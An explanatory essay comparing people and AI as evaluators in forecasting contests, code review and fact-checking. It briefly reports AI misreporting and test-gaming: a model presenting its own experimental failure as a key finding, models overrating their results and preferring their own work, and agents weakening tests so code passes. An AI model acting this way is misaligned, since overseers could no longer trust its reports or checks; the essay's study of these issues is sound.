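
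In October 2025, superforecasters were still clearly ahead of AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

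ForecastBench now publishes its results as 100 × (1 − √Brier), so answering 50% to every question scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives autumn 2026 scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for general-purpose models without special tuning.

ForecastBench doesn't meet the first two conditions for a fair contest. Its 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the current AI systems answer different, later questions. The benchmark adjusts for difficulty, but the Forecasting Research Institute warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, although they do better in teams.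 The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in making it because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a fairer contest. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros"), whom Metaculus chose for their record, answer the same questions as AI systems ("bots"), which can't see the Pros' forecasts. The bot team consists of the ten bots that did best on other questions. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bot team and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. If the Pros typically gave the actual outcome 50%, a score of −20 would mean the bots gave it about 41%, and a score of −1.25 would mean they gave it 49.4%.

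| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

The spring result covers 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer, which implies the interval in the last row. The Pros no longer have the large lead they had in 2025, but the summer data are still consistent with a true gap of several points in either direction.

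Individual Pros have kept more of an advantage than the team has. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, and in summer four did. Bots also do well in open competition. On 20 August, they held first place and half of the top ten in the unfinished summer Metaculus Cup, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with one of the competing AI companies, considers such standings closer to exhibition results than a strict head-to-head test.

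### Questions with a data series or a market price

AI caught up first on dataset questions, where a good forecast mostly requires looking up figures and working out how often something has happened before. The best system matched the superforecasters on these questions in May 2026, and by July the preliminary results ranked 17 entries above them. Bots may have shown the same pattern in Metaculus's spring tournament, where they scored 3.47 on numerical questions, −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on multiple-choice ones. But there were only nine multiple-choice questions and fewer than 30 numerical ones, and Metaculus advises against relying on these differences.

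Superforecasters kept their lead longer on market questions. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* still reported them ahead, 80.3 to 75.8, on ForecastBench's index, equivalent to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059. By 10 August the best AI led 76.6 to 75.6. The superforecasters' index fell even though their forecasts were two years old, because ForecastBench rescales all scores as the average difficulty of its questions changes.

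Both sides saw a market price with each of these questions, so a forecaster might have scored well just by copying it. Dominus therefore compared each forecaster's score with the market's. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that had resolved, the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 (0.0830 against 0.1003, where lower is better). Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on a separate, later set of questions. Of 527 forecasters tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. This comparison puts them at a slight disadvantage, because Dominus used the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than the price in the prompt. But ForecastBench's own baseline models also scored below the 70.9 they could have got by copying the older price. They scored 68.1 with that price and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than always answering 50%.

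About two of the 527 would appear to beat the market by luck alone, and two did: Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Dominus still takes them seriously because other people had singled out both before the analysis.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a company's preprint, reaches a similar conclusion about general-purpose models. Over 25 ForecastBench rounds, their forecasts added almost no information to the market price, and newer models did no better. The superforecasters added at least ten times as much in their single round. If that holds up, someone who already has a market price would gain more from asking a superforecaster than a general-purpose model, even where the two have similar Brier scores. But one round from 2024 is weak evidence, and Cassi's result suggests that specialised systems may have made this out of date.

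Interest-rate decisions show why it is hard to judge from examples. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI forecast US Federal Reserve decisions as well as the market did, partly because it relied on market data. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but the difference in Brier score between 100% and 92% is only 0.0064, and a few wrong forecasts of 100% would cancel many such gains.

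Where a market exists, it is also much harder to beat than a crowd that answers once. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that the average of many models had about twice the market's Brier score, on which lower is better. It attributes earlier findings that AI and human crowds did equally well to the choice of human crowd, volunteers who each forecast at one point in time and couldn't keep reacting to one another as traders do.

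Many decisions involve questions with neither a price nor a long data series, such as how a new conflict will develop. Good Judgment says AI hasn't equalled superforecasters on its clients' questions of this kind, but admits that the sample is small. It also finds that AI is poor at writing such questions, because its drafts assume data that don't exist or leave unclear what would count as a "yes". Forecasting contests can't measure this skill because they give everyone finished questions.

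### Long horizons, rare events, wording and sudden change

Nobody can yet say whether humans or AI models are better at forecasting the distant future. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, but most of those that have resolved are short-term. Metaculus's spring questions all resolved within about five months.

Forecasts of rare events are hard to judge for a different reason. Suppose a type of disaster happens in 1% of cases. A forecaster who always says 5% has an expected Brier score only 0.0016 worse than one who says 1%, although a fivefold error would matter a great deal to an insurer. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and differences between forecasters on these questions barely affect the average score.

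Human and AI forecasters have both made poor predictions about one kind of unusual event, advances in AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that top human forecasters and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Replacing an AI's forecast with a superforecaster's, or averaging the two, would have improved the forecast very little.

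People may do better on questions that depend on exact wording. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave models news articles about each question, which improved accuracy in some subject areas and lowered it in others. The causes of error included "definition drift", in which a model loses track of what a term in the question means, and giving too much weight to rumours and recent events. The models they tested are now old. De Neufville notes that current agents can't always read web pages that a person can open. When the answer depends on the details of such a page, having a person check it for a few minutes could help more than a full human forecast.

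Specialised knowledge gives human forecasters less of an advantage than it used to. For Metaculus Cup questions, the agent that de Neufville works with read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. Private knowledge, such as an employee's awareness that a project is late, may still give humans an advantage, but public tournaments don't test it.

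The main evidence that human forecasters handle sudden change better is an anecdote. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices moved sharply towards an end to interest-rate rises. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. An AI that follows market prices would have changed its forecast. But Good Judgment picked the case afterwards, and no current AI system took part.

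*Conditional forecasts* are the best current candidate for questions that humans still answer better than AI. They estimate how one event would change the chance of another, such as how an election result would affect the risk of a stock market crash. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander consulted still thought AI was behind superforecasters in November 2026, though they had no up-to-date measurement. An organisation could easily send these questions to people, since their form makes them recognisable in advance.

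### Predicting where a forecaster will match the crowd

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., 2024) was an early attempt to find the kinds of question on which AI could keep up with human forecasters, at a time when it generally couldn't. The system searched for news, summarised it and combined several model forecasts. Its accuracy came close to that of the crowd on forecasting websites but didn't match it overall. It did better relative to the crowd when the crowd was unsure, when the question had opened recently and when the search found plenty of relevant articles. A user can check all three conditions before the outcome is known.

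Across 423,396 forecasts on ForecastBench, Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market when its price was near 50%, and worst when it was near 0% or 100%. The difference in Brier score between these groups of questions was 0.035 for the average forecaster, but only 0.013 among the 90 strongest. Part of the reason is that an extreme price leaves little room to improve on the market and much more room to do worse. If the market price is 97% and the event happens, a forecaster can beat the market's Brier score by at most 0.0009, while a forecast of 80% does about 0.04 worse.

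The second condition, timing, also appears in more recent work. *TimeSeek* (2026) proposes combining model forecasts with the market price, using weights that depend on how uncertain the price is and how long the question has been open. Now that AI matches top forecasters overall, the same two factors might show which questions are worth paying a human to forecast. For example, regardless of who is better on average, a question the market puts at 97% is a poor use of a superforecaster's time.

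### Averaging instead of choosing

A router has to choose one source for each case, for example by the AI's confidence. With probabilities there is a third option, to average the two forecasts. Let *a* be the AI's probability and *h* the human's. For any outcome *y*,

((*a* + *h*)/2 − *y*)² = ½(*a* − *y*)² + ½(*h* − *y*)² − ¼(*a* − *h*)²

To check this, write *u* for *a* − *y* and *v* for *h* − *y*. The left side is (*u*² + 2*uv* + *v*²)/4. The right side is (2*u*² + 2*v*²)/4 − (*u*² − 2*uv* + *v*²)/4, which is the same. Averaging over all questions gives

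*B*(average) = ½(*B*(AI) + *B*(human)) − ¼*D*

where *B* is the Brier score and *D* is the mean squared difference between the two forecasts. The averaged forecast is therefore never worse than the midpoint of the two scores, and it improves on that midpoint by a quarter of *D*. If the AI is the better source, the average beats it when

*D* > 2(*B*(human) − *B*(AI))

If the AI scores 0.10 and the human 0.12 (lower is better), averaging their forecasts beats the AI alone only when the mean squared difference between the forecasts exceeds 0.04, a typical disagreement of more than 20 percentage points. At 25 points, the average scores 0.094, which is better than either, but at 10 points it scores 0.1075, which is worse than the AI alone.

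Giving the human less weight makes the condition easier to meet. With a weight *w* on the human forecast, the combined score is (1 − *w*)*B*(AI) + *wB*(human) − *w*(1 − *w*)*D*. A small enough weight helps whenever *D* exceeds the gap, while an equal average helps only when *D* exceeds twice the gap. If *D* is 0.03 in the example, an equal average scores 0.1025, but a weight of one sixth on the human gives 0.0992. The gain is tiny, and in practice one would have to estimate the weight from past questions.

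Averaging human and AI forecasts helps most when the two are equally accurate. If both score 0.10, any disagreement makes the average better than either, by 0.0025 when they differ by 10 percentage points and by 0.01 when they differ by 20. So even if humans lose their lead, that is no reason to stop asking them. The formula also holds within any class of questions, and *D*, unlike the accuracy gap, can be measured before the outcomes are known.

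### What combining forecasts has achieved

The superforecasters' 57 market questions are a first test of the formula. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173, so averaging their forecasts with the market price would have improved on their forecasts alone only if the two typically differed by more than about 19 percentage points. The difference was probably smaller, because they had seen an earlier price and some of them used it in their reasoning. Averaging would therefore also have counted the price twice.

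*AIA Forecaster* tests whether adding market prices to an AI's forecasts improves them. In liquid markets, where many people trade, the AI was less accurate than the price, but combining the two was more accurate than either alone. On ForecastBench's market questions, the combination scored 0.079 and the AI alone 0.075 (lower is better), so adding the price didn't help.

We can roughly estimate how an equal average of the Pro and bot forecasts would have scored on Metaculus. Because the score is logarithmic, the averaged forecast beats the midpoint of the two teams' scores by about an eighth of the mean squared difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. The spread of the 99 spring scores implies a gain of about 0.4 points. The midpoint was 0.6 points below the Pros' score, so the average would have roughly matched the Pros and beaten the bots by about a point. In summer the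 midpoint was only 0.13 points below the Pros' score, so the average would probably have beaten both teams.

Adding forecasters to a team doesn't always help. In spring the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, but larger teams did worse. In summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. The weaker bots lowered average accuracy, and their different opinions didn't make up for it. But *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that repeats what the others say.

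People and AI can also combine their views by trading in the same market. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) ran markets on whether published scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. Mixed markets did at least as well as AI-only markets in most fields. Human-only markets did best in some fields, and the mixed market did best in another. A typical market had 30 to 40 people, so these differences between fields may not last.

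Showing people the AI's forecast before they make their own can undo the benefit of averaging the two. The survey cites an experiment in which AI assistance made human forecasters more accurate, even when the assistant was deliberately overconfident, and de Neufville reports that top forecasters already use AI in their research. Suppose assistance improves the human score in the example from 0.12 to 0.10, but reduces the typical disagreement with the AI from 25 points to 5. The human is now as accurate as the AI, but the score of the averaged forecast worsens from 0.094 to 0.099. An organisation that plans to average the forecasts should collect the human ones before anyone sees the AI's.

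## Code review: what maintainers catch that tests and AI reviewers miss

A code reviewer may have to decide whether anyone should have asked for a change at all, whereas forecasting contests give everyone finished questions. In *code review*, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it becomes part of the program. In open-source projects, the author submits the change as a *pull request*, and a *maintainer*, one of the people who run the project, either merges it or asks for improvements.

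A code reviewer looks for bugs in the changed lines and for security flaws, checks that the change does what was requested, and judges whether the project needs it and whether its design fits the existing code. Running the program can often settle whether something is a bug, but no such test exists for good design, so the reference answer there is usually a maintainer's opinion.

### Bugs in short pieces of code

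By 2024, AI was already better than contract programmers at finding bugs in short programs. OpenAI had trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) compared it with contractors from the pool that helped train ChatGPT. These contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience, typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer, and could run the code and look things up.

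The comparison used two kinds of bug. Contractors inserted some into ChatGPT's answers, recorded each one, and tried to make sure an AI critic missed it at least once in three attempts. The others were ChatGPT's own mistakes, which a human rater had already noticed. Both kinds therefore favoured people over the AI.

CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT both caught many more of the hidden bugs than the contractors did. Raters who didn't know who wrote each critique preferred the AI's to the human's more than 80% of the time for hidden bugs and 63% of the time for natural ones. But CriticGPT reported more non-existent bugs and trivial complaints than people did.

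In a third arrangement, a contractor edited CriticGPT's critique. These pairs caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than people working alone. The contractors mainly filtered the AI's claims, often removing comments and less often adding them. CriticGPT could also reduce its false alarms by listing fewer problems, but then it missed more real ones. The pairs achieved a better balance between catching bugs and avoiding false alarms than CriticGPT alone did at any setting.

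McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poor results mostly to short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs. A maintainer who knows the code well would have fewer such gaps. The code was also short and in a single file, so the experiment is weak evidence about bugs that arise when distant parts of a large program interact.

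CriticGPT also helped choose what people should check. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that one rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the critique revealed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The 24% figure covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged, so the gap doesn't measure how much a critique helps the person reading it. But checking flagged answers was a better use of a second rater's time than checking random ones.

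### What developers do with an AI reviewer's comments

CriticGPT had access only to the answer it was reviewing. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI reviewer that could also search a project's whole codebase and run the program. It reviews every pull request within OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 a day from outside the company.

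Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The rate was 53% on pull requests written by people and 46% on those written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. These rates don't measure accuracy, because a developer may ignore a correct but minor comment or accept a wrong one to get the change merged. OpenAI gives no matching rate for human reviewers, so the figures show that the AI's comments are useful but not whether a colleague's would be more useful.

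OpenAI chose to have the reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. The aim is to post the comments with the highest value of

*P*(correct) × *C*(saved) − *C*(checking) − *P*(incorrect) × *C*(false alarm)

where each *P* is a probability and each *C* a cost or saving. Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm costs another 10 in distraction and lost trust. If the bug would otherwise cost an hour later on, the comment is worth posting once it has a 21% chance of being right. If it concerns a point of style that would cost 6 minutes, the chance has to be about 94%.

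An AI reviewer tuned in this way leaves out most small objections to style and design, so a developer who gets no comments learns little about either. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Developers can instruct the same model to report as many findings as possible, however, so the lack of design comments in its usual output is poor evidence that only people notice design problems.

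### Security flaws

The evidence on security is thinner and favours AI. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes programming tasks that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built from open-source projects. While auditing the tasks, an AI agent found a vulnerability in one project's code. People confirmed the finding and reported it to the maintainers, who had evidently overlooked it.

In an example from McAleese and colleagues, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside one folder, "/safedir". Its solution checked whether the file's full path began with that name, which would also allow files in a folder called "/safedir-old". CriticGPT pointed out the error.

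Both are single cases that the AI's developers chose to report, and neither shows how many flaws the AI missed. They are still a reason not to assume that security review needs a human. A person may be more useful for deciding whom the program should trust. A tool that runs any command it receives is dangerous on a public website but may be what an administrator wants, and the code alone doesn't always show which use is intended.

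### Changes that pass the tests but that maintainers would reject

The best evidence that people catch what automated checks miss comes from a study by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A solution counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests. Four maintainers of three of these projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes and said whether they would merge them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them which changes came from AI.

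The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, even though all of them had already been merged. METR therefore divides the acceptance rate for AI-written changes by that figure. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, scores from maintainers were 24 percentage points lower than scores from the tests.

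Without the adjustment, maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, compared with 32% of the human-written ones. Half or more of the rejections may therefore reflect strictness or inconsistency that also leads maintainers to reject good human code. A single maintainer's decision is a noisy way to judge a change, as a single moderator's was for a disputed post.

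Some of the rejected changes were badly styled or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem, even though they had passed the tests. Maintainers accepted Claude 4 Opus's changes hardly more often than its predecessor's, but many of its rejected changes now failed only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on that. GPT-5 wrote considerably lower-quality code than Anthropic's models.

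METR also estimated how long a task can be, measured by the time a person would need, before a model fails half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when tests judged the work and 8 minutes when maintainers did. Both figures are rough because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but the gap is large.

The study put the models at a disadvantage by giving them a single attempt, since human developers normally revise their work after comments. But it also favored the models because the maintainers ignored missing tests. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was more than a year old by December 2026.

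The greater limitation for finding where humans still outperform AI evaluators is that METR compared maintainers with tests rather than with an AI reviewer. An AI that had read the project's guidelines might have raised many of the same objections. The study shows that passing tests isn't enough to justify merging a change, but it doesn't show who should do the remaining checks.

### Writing down what a maintainer wants

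Cognition's benchmark, FrontierCode, turns maintainers' judgment into criteria that software can apply. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks from 36 projects. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. They wrote the criteria and marked some as *blockers*, meaning they would refuse to merge a change that failed one.

One task was to create a function, LOG_WARNING, and use it for every warning a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of multi-line warnings but sent the other lines straight to the error output, which the maintainer had made a blocker. Users would see the same text either way, but if someone later changed LOG_WARNING to save warnings in a file, only the first line of each would be saved.

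The maintainers don't read the solutions when a new model takes the test.

| Question about the change | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Does it solve the problem? | Tests, which an AI sometimes adapts to fit the solution |
| Does it break other code or formatting rules? | The project's automatic checks |
| Do its new tests detect the original problem? | Running them on the old code, where they must fail |
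| Does it alter only what it needs to? | Limits on files and lines, sometimes with an AI's judgment |
| Does it follow the project's conventions? | An AI grader with written instructions |

The scores therefore don't show that people review code better than AI does. If the grading is sound, they suggest nearly the opposite, that an AI can apply a maintainer's standard once the maintainer has written it down. To help make the grading sound, Lu and colleagues had each task's author try to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution, then write a valid but unusual one to check that it passed. However, Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a review of the next version by a research group that studies AI progress, gives the verdict "Not enough info".

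On the harder FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, while the other six models that Cognition lists scored below 30%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 49.1% for its newer model Fable 5.2. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that clears them all scores the weighted share of criteria it meets, so the share of solutions that clear every blocker is at least as high as the score. By this standard, Opus 5.5 produced a mergeable change at least 45.5% of the time, and possibly a good deal more often.

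### Requests that leave things unsaid

Checking a change against a request is easy when the request spells everything out. Cognition reports that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications but still struggle to infer what a short request implies. FrontierCode 2.0 therefore includes criteria for thoroughness. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, the solution should fix both.

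The person who made the request has an advantage here because they know what they meant. The AI lacks this information, as it lacked the physicians' knowledge about bleeding patients, but some of it can be given to the AI in writing. Knowing what they meant doesn't make people thorough, though. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, and Cognition says its audits often found subtle errors in the originals. Maintainers, like AI, miss things in everyday work that they notice when they have 40 hours and automated help.

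Tests are least useful when a program runs as intended but answers the wrong question. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Checking the code for bugs would not have revealed the mistake, but a researcher who asked why so many answers were missing could have found it.

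The experiment was part of a trial in which six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the work by the standards it applies to employees, where 100% means that it could hand the task over to AI. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment.

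A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported hand-graded averages of 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempt and struggled to identify the key findings.

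These are a few tasks from one organisation, and most are not code review. They also measure how well AI does the work, not how well it judges someone else's work. Still, a reviewer who can't tell which findings matter will have trouble noticing that a report emphasises the wrong one. Epoch's experience also suggests that human advantages like these can disappear quickly. It dropped a simple chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

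### Whether AI-written code needs human reviewers more

AI now writes much of the code that AI reviews, so a bias towards its own work could matter a great deal. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found a related bias when models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between products, or between academic papers, based on descriptions. The models tended to choose the ones that an AI had described.

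Models may also overrate what they have achieved. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, and Owen and Bye warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise". A team choosing between an AI's solution and a person's therefore shouldn't let that AI decide.

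The evidence of bias is weaker for finding bugs than for choosing between two solutions. Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewer code with known bugs. It found fewer bugs in code written by Codex than in code written by humans, and the gap grew when the reviewer had less computing time. The same underlying model wrote and reviewed the Codex code, so it may have repeated its own oversights. But the two sets contained different bugs, which may not have been equally hard to find. The test also included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it left out any that everyone had missed.

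Even if AI reviewers do worse on AI-written code, people may not outperform them on it. All the code in the CriticGPT experiment came from ChatGPT, and models from the same family still caught more of the bugs than contractors did. AI authorship is easy to recognise in advance when an agent submits the change, but there are too many such changes for this to help much in deciding where to send a few reviewers.

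A human reviewer can be worth having without outperforming the AI, however, because a team can fix every bug that either of them finds. If the AI finds 60% of the bugs and the person 40%, together they find 76% if they miss bugs independently, but only 60% if the person finds nothing new. The drawbacks of adding a person are the time they take and the false alarms they raise. Their value therefore depends mostly on how many bugs only they find. Neither OpenAI study reports this number, but McAleese and colleagues' pairs were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone, which suggests that those contractors found few bugs that CriticGPT missed. Reviewers whose background differs from the AI's training, such as maintainers who remember why earlier designs failed, might find more.

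### Proofs, stronger reviewers and the volume of code

There is a good case that people will soon have little to do in checking that code is correct. One reason is that a computer can check a mathematical proof that a program meets its *specification*, an exact written statement of what it must do. Unlike tests, such a proof covers every possible input, so nobody has to read the program to look for violations of the specification.

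Somebody still has to get the specification right. If it requires only that a sorting function return a list in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list meets it, and a computer will accept the proof. Requiring the output to contain exactly the same items as the input rules out that function. But no proof can determine whether a customer wanted invoices sorted by date or by amount.

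AI reviewers are also getting better. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. An earlier METR study found weak evidence that maintainers' standards were a more lasting obstacle, since test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance. But among models that were the best available at release, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, so it gives little reason to expect that AI will keep falling short of what maintainers want.

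The volume of code is also an obstacle to human review. In October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer alone handled 100,000 outside pull requests a day. McAleese and colleagues' contractors took 50 minutes on each short example. At that rate, reading a day's pull requests would take about 83,000 hours, which is a full day's work for more than 10,000 people.

Deciding what the code should do is the part of review that people have the best reason to keep. The benchmarks barely test it, because SWE-bench consists of problems that a project chose to fix and FrontierCode of changes that a maintainer wanted. A model never has to reject a feature as not worth having. A maintainer who refuses a well-written feature may be thinking of the years of support it would need, or of users who depend on the present behaviour. An AI can point out these drawbacks, perhaps more completely than a person would, but the people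 responsible for the project have to decide whether to accept them, and their decision partly determines what the right answer is, just as a user's preference between two replies partly determines which is better.

A maintainer can make this decision without reading every line, by examining the request, the specification and the tests and leaving the search for bugs to AI. Changes to the specification or tests deserve particular attention, because an agent can make a failing program pass by weakening the test. A simple script can flag these changes before anyone reviews the code by listing which test and specification files a pull request modifies.

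## Fact-checking AI answers: handing over when the AI is unsure

A program's maintainer partly decides what counts as a good change to it, but nobody decides whether strawberries contain vitamin C. On factual questions, people can therefore improve on an AI's verdict only where they are right and it is wrong. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for such cases by having people judge the sentences an AI fact-checker was least sure about.

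### Checking one sentence fifty times

The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical example would be a statement, in an answer about green lakes, that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilise algae. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the reference answer.

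The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from fact-checks written by people. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on each claim, picked out word-for-word quotes and explained what they implied. It then rated the whole sentence, counting it as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate.

The AI rater judges each sentence 50 times. A program discards the judgments with formatting errors, leaving about 33 on average. The most common verdict among these becomes the AI's answer, and its confidence is the share of them with that verdict. If 20 of 33 judgments are "accurate" and 13 are "inaccurate", the answer is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. With only two possible verdicts, the confidence always lies between 0.5 and 1.

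An AI that makes the same mistake in every attempt gets a confidence of 1, so this score can reveal only errors the AI makes inconsistently. With 33 attempts, a confidence near 0.62 also has a standard error of about 0.08, so a second run would move some sentences across any threshold.

### Where people did better than the AI

Jain and colleagues recruited 475 people through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, and selected them for general competence rather than skill at fact-checking. They could search the web but saw nothing from the AI. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average, and the majority verdict counted as the human answer.

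The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the human majority on 80.6%. Using the human answer wherever the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, and the AI's answer everywhere else, raised accuracy to 89.3%. The middle row of the table is calculated from the other two.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
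| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

On the 280 sentences, people gave about 30 more right answers than the AI, which is 1.6% of the whole set. Judging these sentences would take about 60 hours at the raters' average pace of 25 ratings an hour, or two hours for each additional right answer.

The method worked because the confidence score picked out sentences the AI often got wrong, and people's accuracy fell less on them than the AI's did. The AI's accuracy was about 32 points lower on these sentences than on the rest, and people's was about 11 points lower. If people's accuracy had fallen as far as the AI's, they would have been right on about 50% of the 280 sentences, and handing these over would have lowered overall accuracy by 1.5 points. An appendix to the paper gives the human majority's overall accuracy as 84.7%, without explaining why this differs from 80.6%. With that figure, the human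 drop would be about 16 points, still only half the AI's.

Jain and colleagues attribute the success partly to good calibration, but for a threshold discrimination matters more.

The second condition can fail even if the first holds. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model answered 37.7% of them correctly, while unassisted people answered only 28.4% correctly.

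### Choosing the threshold

The best threshold is the confidence level where people stop being more accurate than the AI. If the AI is perfectly calibrated and people are right 70% of the time at every confidence level, people should take all cases below 0.70.

The best threshold in the study was about 0.62, and by 0.74 the whole gain had disappeared. People must therefore have given about 30 fewer right answers than the AI on the roughly 300 sentences between those two values. Giving people about twice as many sentences to judge as at the best threshold would have cancelled the benefit, so handing over helps only in a narrow range of cases.

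Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 because it gave some of the best results on the same 1,918 sentences, so the 89.3% is somewhat inflated. The bias is probably small, because many thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. A later round of ratings gave a similar result at 0.62, but it reused the same sentences and AI scores, so it doesn't show that the threshold would work on new material. When Xu and colleagues set thresholds on 40% of their questions and tested them on the rest, routing improved on the AI by only 0.4 points.

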